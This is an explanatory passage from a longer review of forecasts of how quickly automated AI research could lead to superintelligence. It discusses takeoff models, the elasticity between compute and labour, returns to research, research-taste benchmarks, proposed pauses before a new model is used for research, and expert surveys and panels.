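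Some simulations go from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls and ASI comes only after more chips are available. With Lifland's December 2025 values, the model gave a 26% chance that ASI would come less than a year after the Automated Coder (AC), a milestone that precedes SAR, and a 43% chance that it would come within three years.

Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% for his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's help with chip design and production and with the wider economy, which he thought could bring ASI within three years even when taste alone was not enough. He also thought that a company with abundant AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments. His second adjustment, of 17 percentage points, shows how much of the published interval is judgement.

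In the interview, Lifland put his median interval from AC to ASI at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten, but his median dates for the two milestones, 2032 and 2036, were four years apart. These estimates can be consistent because the interval has a long tail. If it might last one year or thirty, the chance of a very long takeoff pushes back the median date for ASI without changing the median interval much. Subtracting one published median date from another will therefore usually give too long an interval. The 2025 figures show the same effect, with steps of 3.6 and 1.9 months but median dates for SAR and ASI nine months apart.

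The model implies a much shorter interval when its users assume the pace that METR reported. Its filtered version gives a median of February 2027 for SAR, and ronbodkin puts the project's median for TED-AI at July 2027, five months later. A rough calculation suggests that the interval to SIAR would also be short. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, SIAR is six standard deviations above the best researcher. At the 2025 pace, which the model puts at three standard deviations a year, that progress would take two years. At nearly twice that pace, it would take about a year, even if AI research never sped up.

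Two years is far less than the 19 human-only years in the older forecast, partly because a year at the 2025 pace includes new chips and growing teams, whereas a human-only year holds chips and team size fixed. The calculation also assumes that taste will keep improving at the same rate well beyond any human level.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the step from excellent AI research to excellence at everything else is the roughest part of the model. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. People who expect a long wait often expect it here, because an AI may need data from law offices, hospitals or factories that a faster research team cannot produce. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not claim to have settled it. The objection does not affect the estimates for SIAR, but it is a good reason to trust a five-month interval between SAR and TED-AI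 much less than the date of SAR.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its findings, Cotra drew the most striking conclusion from them with very little modelling. AI had gone from speeding up progress modestly to nearly doubling it in about a year's worth of progress. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes her next step. If the acceleration continues smoothly, AI progress at this doubled pace will double its pace again within six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. These times add up to one year:

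6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

In theory, progress would then become infinitely fast. Cotra expects progress to hit a ceiling on software efficiency first, but thinks the ceiling is very far away. On this reasoning, "extreme superintelligence" would arrive within a year, counting both the time to SAR and the interval after it.

The sum holds only if each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress, one year's worth at the original pace. METR's findings cover only about one such doubling, so they cannot show whether the next will take more progress. The table shows the total under other assumptions.

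| Progress needed to double the pace | Next three doublings | Time until the pace becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Always one old year's worth | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 1 year |
| Always two old years' worth | 12, 6 and 3 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much as for the last doubling | 9, 7 and 5 months | 3 years |
| Twice as much as for the last doubling | 12, 12 and 12 months | Never |

The second row deserves as much attention as the first. Davidson notes that while AI's contribution was growing, scores on the capabilities index rose by about as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, because progress had already sped up. Counting all of that rise doubles Cotra's total to two years. But if AI's contribution grew mostly in 2026, as METR's account suggests, counting one year's worth may be more accurate.

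Cotra's version also puts most of the progress very late. Each doubling of the pace brings only one year's worth of progress at the old rate, so after ten and a half months AI would have advanced by three such years, close to Davidson's three years of progress in one. Any further progress comes in the last six weeks, when the pace has to double in 23 days, then 11, then 6. A company would have to design, train and test each improvement within these times, and one slow training run would break the pattern.

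Three years' worth of progress could still be enough to produce a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). If AI's research taste already matches that of a company's median researcher, improving at the AI Futures Model's rate of three standard deviations a year would bring it to the SIAR level, nine standard deviations above the median. The evidence on AI's current research taste conflicts, so this extrapolation is worth taking seriously but isn't enough reason to expect that result.

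Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. It takes METR's very uncertain estimate at face value and assumes that AI's contribution grows smoothly. If the pace grows by a factor of *g* with each year's worth of progress at the old pace, the whole series takes 1 ÷ (*g* − 1) years. A factor of 2 gives one year, 1.7 gives 17 months, and 1.3 gives more than three years. Mowshowitz also makes the general point that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the dates.

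If Tadepalli is right that part of the past year's gain came from extra chips for experiments, the company could repeat that gain in six months, and again in three, only by adding chips just as quickly. Other errors could make the estimated date too late. According to Häggström, Cotra wants people to take the result seriously because it isn't clear whether a more realistic model would give a later date or an earlier one.

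Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew on METR's findings and similar mathematical models to put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. He thought it more likely than not within three years. This is a more reasonable use of the extrapolation than treating a year as the expected wait, because it leaves most of the probability for cases where the doublings slow down.

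## Testing the assumptions that set the interval

Estimates of the interval between automated research and superintelligence range from a few months to decades. Forecasters mostly accept the same arithmetic but disagree about what limits research, whether skill at AI research carries over to other work, and whether anyone will slow down on purpose.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and automation would multiply the researchers without adding chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's models. The estimate divides the ten trillion tokens that the company's chips can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model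 uses on a day's research. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A short interval requires this labour to make up for the shortage of experiments, for example by designing better ones.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company with an elasticity of 1 uses twice as much computing power per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 2.58 uses about six times as much. With an elasticity of 0, the company keeps the same ratio, because extra computing power is useless without extra researchers.

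The table assumes a company in which labour and experiments matter equally at first, and whose labour then increases 100-fold with no added computing power. The last column gives the time needed for research that would have taken ten years at the old rate.

| Elasticity | Research output | Output with unlimited labour | Time for ten years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | Unlimited | 3 months |
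| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited | 1 year |
| 0.87 | 7 times | About 100 times | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 5 years |
| 0 | No change | No change | 10 years |

Cotra's calculation of labour uplift and METR's eight-parameter model both used an elasticity of 1. The AI Futures Model's central value works out at about 0.87.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when research was assumed to need staff and raw computing power, but indistinguishable from zero when it was assumed to need staff and experiments close to the size of the best current models. An explosion on fixed chips is plausible under the first estimate and very unlikely under the second.

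Both results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that chips can replace people. But the largest models also grew. If the price of computing power falls tenfold while a frontier training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. On this reading, experiments became more expensive and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that companies could not use people instead.

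The data are too weak to settle which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts included staff who did no research. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would bias the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could then be badly wrong.

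Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gave the same information, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, which is a matter of research taste.

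More chips would also help. In METR's model, the relative importance of labour and computing power hardly affects the date of 99% automation, because both grow quickly. But that result is less reassuring for an interval of months, when there would be little time to install chips. An elasticity slightly below 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence cannot rule out 0.5, which would lengthen a one-year interval to five years.

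### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Progress on fixed chips can accelerate only if the returns to research, *r*, also stay above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate of *r* to earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
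|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The ranges are wide because nobody has good data on either half of the calculation. If progress is steady, then

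*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and efficiency both triple each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. But they cite estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still tripled, *r* would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

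Research inputs are no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues describe other errors that bias estimates of *r* in opposite directions. Some algorithms improved results only because companies were also adding chips, so *r* would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Economists have also tested these growth models mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, so the models may fail at the speeds of an intelligence explosion.

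The usual models assume that enough mediocre researchers equal one brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students could outdo the lead developer of the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip, and adds a second condition, that both must improve fast enough. If AI does more work per chip but can't take on new tasks, progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If it takes on new tasks without doing more work per chip, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

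AI seems to be taking on new tasks quickly enough for progress to accelerate, but efficiency growth is close to the borderline. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out experiments, so a shortage of computing power for them could still prevent an explosion in the simulations where progress accelerated.

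Cunningham and colleagues start from how useful AI is now. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if AI's help had grown over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added only 9%. The speed-up they report has since tripled, to about twelvefold. By the same generous method, that rise would pass the threshold only if it came from fewer than about eight points of progress.

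Chan and colleagues' example of nine doublings in software efficiency, about a 500-fold gain, shows how much *r* matters. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and all nine take 17 months. By the end, research is more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. With an *r* of 1, the nine doublings would take 41 months. With an *r* of about 0.8, each would take 31% longer than the last, and all nine would take 12.5 years. All three values of *r* are well within the published ranges.

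### Whether research taste follows soon after coding

Slow progress in research taste would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It would also lengthen the interval afterwards, when AI's taste has to improve far beyond any human's.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the finished version of P-Zero Research's test, provides the best evidence for rapid progress. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code so that the models' coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The test has eight research problems, each with up to 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert on each problem.

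The experts needed 2.3 times as much experiment time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and they cost about 30 times as much. The best models' score on this measure had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the faster rate continued for a year, the ratio would grow from 2.3 to 37, compared with about 4 at the older rate.

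The quality of the final results, however, doubled about every 15 months throughout, without accelerating. The two measures can differ because a model that matches the expert's final result in half the time has a twofold speed advantage, even if it barely improves on that result afterward. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's final result, but they are not improving faster at going beyond it, which is what the interval to superintelligence depends on.

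Like the preliminary version, the test uses problems that someone else has chosen and whose answers are quick to check, so it leaves out the hardest parts of a research leader's job.

Even so, speed helps when experiments are scarce, because it eases the shortage of computing power. The models were also cheap enough that a company could spend far more on each problem, which might improve the final results.

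When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone would cause an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. Because the final results did not accelerate, 19 months is better read as an upper limit on the shift this evidence supports.

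### Whether training time, chips or data set a floor

Even if research speeds up, developers still have to train each new model. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Suppose the research for four successive models takes 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about 11 months in total. If each model also needs a three-month training run, the total is about 23 months, and training takes up 80% of the time spent on the fourth model.

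Such a floor would invalidate Cotra's extrapolation, which fits endless doublings of the pace into one year. If every doubling required a new three-month run, only four would fit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay in its model of AI research. The delay covers the whole time between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity, including testing and deployment as well as training.

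Companies can get around the delay by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level with a shorter run. A company that uses its efficiency gains to finish sooner has less left over for making the model better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

A recent training delay gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed the delay, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that holding up a main training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure comes from the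 AI Futures Model rather than from observation, but it shows that one late run matters little if research can continue without it.

**Chips.** Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. METR's team at Anthropic saw no clear bottleneck for the coming year, but shortages of power or money, or local opposition, could become bottlenecks over a longer interval. Protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

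Chip supply could also limit progress because many of the best algorithms give large gains only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. Effective compute then rises with the square of training compute, so a thousandfold gain in effective compute requires about 32 times as much training compute. If training compute grows as fast as the chip supply, the gain takes almost three years, however good the AI researchers are. The real relationship is probably much less strict, but any dependence of this kind lengthens the interval.

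Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts after these have been checked. The same method should suit much of AI research, where a model can test a change and measure the effect. It suits biology less well, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow. A lack of data is therefore more likely to delay superintelligence in other fields than in AI research.

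### Whether superhuman AI research spreads to everything else

People who expect superintelligence soon after SAR assume that an AI that excels at AI research can quickly learn to excel at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills needed to find better algorithms from the broad skills that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow skills have to improve for the feedback loop to run, so AI research could accelerate sharply while AI remained mediocre at managing a hospital.

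The usual reply is that an AI with narrow skills can produce one with broad skills. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might invent a training method that needs far fewer examples, and an AI trained that way could learn medicine or law from little new data. Cunningham and colleagues accept this possibility but consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

If other fields do require their own data, the speed of progress depends on how quickly feedback arrives. If an AI needs ten rounds of learning from patients, and each treatment takes six months to show its effect, the process takes five years even if the research between rounds takes no time. An accurate simulation of the human body would remove most of the wait, but someone would have to build it first.

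**The case for slow diffusion.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest argument that change will be gradual in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, first using those products, and slowly reorganising industries around them. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up the reorganisation, which depends on how quickly people, firms and laws can change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

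Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases in an outside test. Hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand evidence before they trust such a system, and collecting it takes time. Developers also learn some things only through use. A driverless car company discovers rare hazards by driving more miles, and it cannot safely put a million cars on the road to discover them all at once.

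The essay also questions how much power superintelligence would bring. Computers play chess far better than people because speed and memory matter so much in the game. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, where chance limits everyone, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect many jobs to shift to supervising AI, with people keeping control of the important decisions.

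Both have continued to study the gap between what AI can do and what people can rely on it to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with Stephan Rabanser and others, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that also supports the gradual view. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

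This argument is much stronger for the economy than for the interval to superintelligence. AI companies are the first users of their own models, and they can adopt a new one without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from almost none to about a quarter in roughly half a year. Superintelligence could therefore arrive inside an AI company while most hospitals are still testing much older systems.

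Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" (2025), written with several members of the AI Futures Project, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be one if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when such systems will exist, and evidence on slow adoption cannot settle that question.

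MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and expect rapid technological progress to cause an "industrial explosion", a fast and lasting rise in industry's rate of growth. They sketch a model in which thinking accounts for about 70% of research effort, and physical work and equipment account for the rest. If AI multiplied the thinking a hundredfold and nothing else changed, research effort would rise about 25-fold. The results would still have to pass through factories, supply chains and safety tests, which Chan and colleagues concede could prevent even generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much.

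Slow adoption could indirectly lengthen the interval to superintelligence. AI companies buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue, so if customers adopted AI slowly and investors lost patience, researchers would have fewer chips. Apart from this effect, the normal-technology view should move a forecast for transformative AI by years or decades, and a forecast for superintelligence by much less.

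### Whether anyone slows down

The forecasts also assume that companies will use each new model for research as soon as it is ready. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

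How much time the rule adds depends on whether research continues during the wait. Suppose each model does research twice as fast as the one before, so that four rounds take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. If all research stopped for 60 days in each round, the rule would add eight months. But the company could keep using the previous model during the wait. In the third round, the older model would do two-thirds of the work in two months, and the new one would finish the rest in two weeks. The round would then take 2.5 months, compared with 3.5 if research had stopped.

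| Round | No wait | 60 days, research stops | 60 days, older model continues | 90 days, older model continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 8 months | 7 months | 7.5 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 2.75 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 11.25 months | 19.25 months | 15 months | 16.5 months |

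With the older model in use, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds about four to five months. Lifland's much more detailed simulation gives a similar result. If the rule began in January 2027, it would delay SAR by a median of about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by 3.5 to 5 months, so the interval between them would grow by 1.5 to 3 months.

The rule would matter more in a very fast takeoff. If each round kept taking half as long as the one before, rounds would soon take only days without the rule. The rule would make research on any given day depend on models at least two months old, so runaway progress could not happen within a few weeks.

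Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule covers every improvement, however small, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". That might let a company advance through many small steps. The regulator would have to add up those steps, much as developers compare new models with a baseline from a fixed year when they test for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has so far agreed to a shorter version. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would add at most 84 days over six generations of models, which he considers absurdly little given the danger. In Lifland's simulation, where other research continues during the wait, following the rule throughout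 the takeoff would delay Anthropic by about two weeks in reaching SAR and four weeks in reaching TED-AI.

Amodei opposes a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and because of AI's potential benefits. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues also warn that if an American company trained a SAR soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. Racing ahead would then protect the lead less well than Amodei's argument requires.

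A delay of months is small compared with the uncertainty about *r*, but people can choose whether to delay. An agreement lasting years, like the one imagined in *AI 2040*, would change the interval more than almost any technical assumption.

### How far each assumption moves the interval

These effects overlap, so a forecaster cannot simply add them up. For instance, better taste makes up for some of the missing experiments, and a required wait adds little if training runs already take three months.

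| Assumption behind a short interval | If it is wrong, the interval becomes | Rough size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour can make up for limited experiments | Longer | One year becomes about five if the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 1 |
| Ideas do not get harder to find too quickly | Longer | Nine doublings of efficiency take 17 months at an *r* of 1.4 and over 12 years at 0.8 |
| Research taste follows soon after coding | Longer, with SAR also later | Rapid progress in taste brings superintelligence forward by up to 19 months, a gain that slow progress would remove |
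| Training time sets no floor | Longer | Up to a year over four rounds |
| Software can keep improving without more chips | Longer | Almost three years for a thousandfold gain in the extreme case |
| Skill at AI research spreads quickly to other fields | Longer for TED-AI and superintelligence, much longer for transformative AI | Possibly years for the first two, and decades for transformative AI |
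| Nobody slows down | Longer | One and a half to three months between SAR and TED-AI with a 60 to 90 day wait, and years with an international agreement |

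## Asking experts and checking past forecasts

Current data cannot settle the assumptions behind estimates of the time left before superintelligence, so forecasters also ask what other people expect. Surveys and panels include people who weigh the same arguments differently, and some of their older forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### How a survey produces a date

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

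One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, so the change in wording doubled the estimate. Perhaps a question that mentions 40 years makes distant dates seem normal. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

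Each respondent supplied three points, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them to get a probability for every year. This type of curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve implied 99.98%. Errors like this made little difference to the overall result.

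The method of combining the curves matters much more. AI Impacts averaged everyone's probability for each year. Suppose five people put the chance by 2045 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 92%. The average is 32%, but the median is 5%. Averaging dates instead of probabilities doesn't work. When AI Impacts asked one group how many years it would be before machines had even odds of being able to do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean up to 784,000 years.

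AI Impacts' method gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Adamczewski pooled the answers to that question with the answers to the one about occupations, used the median instead of the average, and got 2073. He had very little confidence that the median was the better choice, but was much more confident that reports should show how far experts disagree. The middle half of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%.

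### Why two similar questions gave 2047 and 2116

The question about occupations asked when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Averaged in the same way, the answers give a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. This gap makes little sense if respondents read both questions as written. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

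Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they listed several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although the question asked only when doing so would be feasible.

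Whatever the cause, the wording moved the date by more than any change in AI between two of these surveys has. The date in a claim like "Experts expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore depends partly on which question the writer picked, and Adamczewski found that people had reported the result for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. The surveys are more useful for tracking change, since AI Impacts has repeated its questions with almost the same wording.

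According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the first such poll took place in 1972, when Donald Michie questioned a lecture audience at University College London. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll that produced earlier dates than the surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the poll's largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees had reason to think the technology was near. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first AI Impacts survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate one from 2019.

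| Year | Who answered | Even odds of human-level AI, or AI that does every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A lecture audience | Most said 50 years or more | Not asked |
| 2012–13 | 170 people, 72 of them from the conference | 2040 to 2050 | Not asked |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | 2060 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 | 2164 |
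| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 2116 |

For tasks, the expected wait was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Most of the fall came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Some people from the 2016 survey also answered the 2019 one, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to mean much.

Some narrower questions in 2023 bear more directly on automated research. Respondents thought AI would take 19 years to become able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 17 years to become able to install the wiring in a new house. When they named a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. They know these fields best, so they may have seen difficulties that outsiders miss, but they may also have found it hard to imagine a machine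 doing their own work.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked what would happen once high-level machine intelligence existed. The table gives the median answers from 2023, when just under 300 people answered each question.

| After high-level machine intelligence | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
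| AI is vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

These answers imply a long interval. If the chance of vastly superhuman AI rises steadily from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty, it passes 50% after about 24 years. The interval also starts late, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people have already passed the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In December 2025, by contrast, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the Automated Coder (AC), an earlier milestone.

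The answers have also hardly changed. Only one of the five medians moved between 2016 and 2023, with the chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years rising from 50% to 60%. Over the same period, researchers moved their date for human-level AI 14 years earlier. They seem to have treated the new language models as evidence about when human-level AI would arrive but not about what would follow. That is defensible, since nobody had observed any part of the interval between human-level and vastly superhuman AI. But it means the survey mostly records researchers' opinions of a theoretical argument that few of them had reason to study closely.

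AI Impacts has run one later round, in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Their forecast for mathematics has already proved badly wrong.

### Panels and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

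The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this wave, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047.

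The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees in this century. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is a higher bar. A small part of the difference may come from asking when other panellists will agree, since people could argue about a system for years after it appears.

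LEAP has already had trouble with questions of this type. In an early wave, experts predicted on average that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world had seen "rapid" AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two figures can differ widely, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

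The eighth wave also included a question about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' longer forecast, a horizon of eight hours in 2030, is harder to explain. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months means doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend, but then reaching eight hours by the middle of 2030 means doubling only once every three years or so. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown just after 2026 or answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

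Panellists have changed their views only slightly. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Two later waves covered consequences rather than dates. The ninth was about risks, and experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which was about possible benefits. LEAP's last published dates for AGI are therefore six months older than METR's findings at Anthropic.

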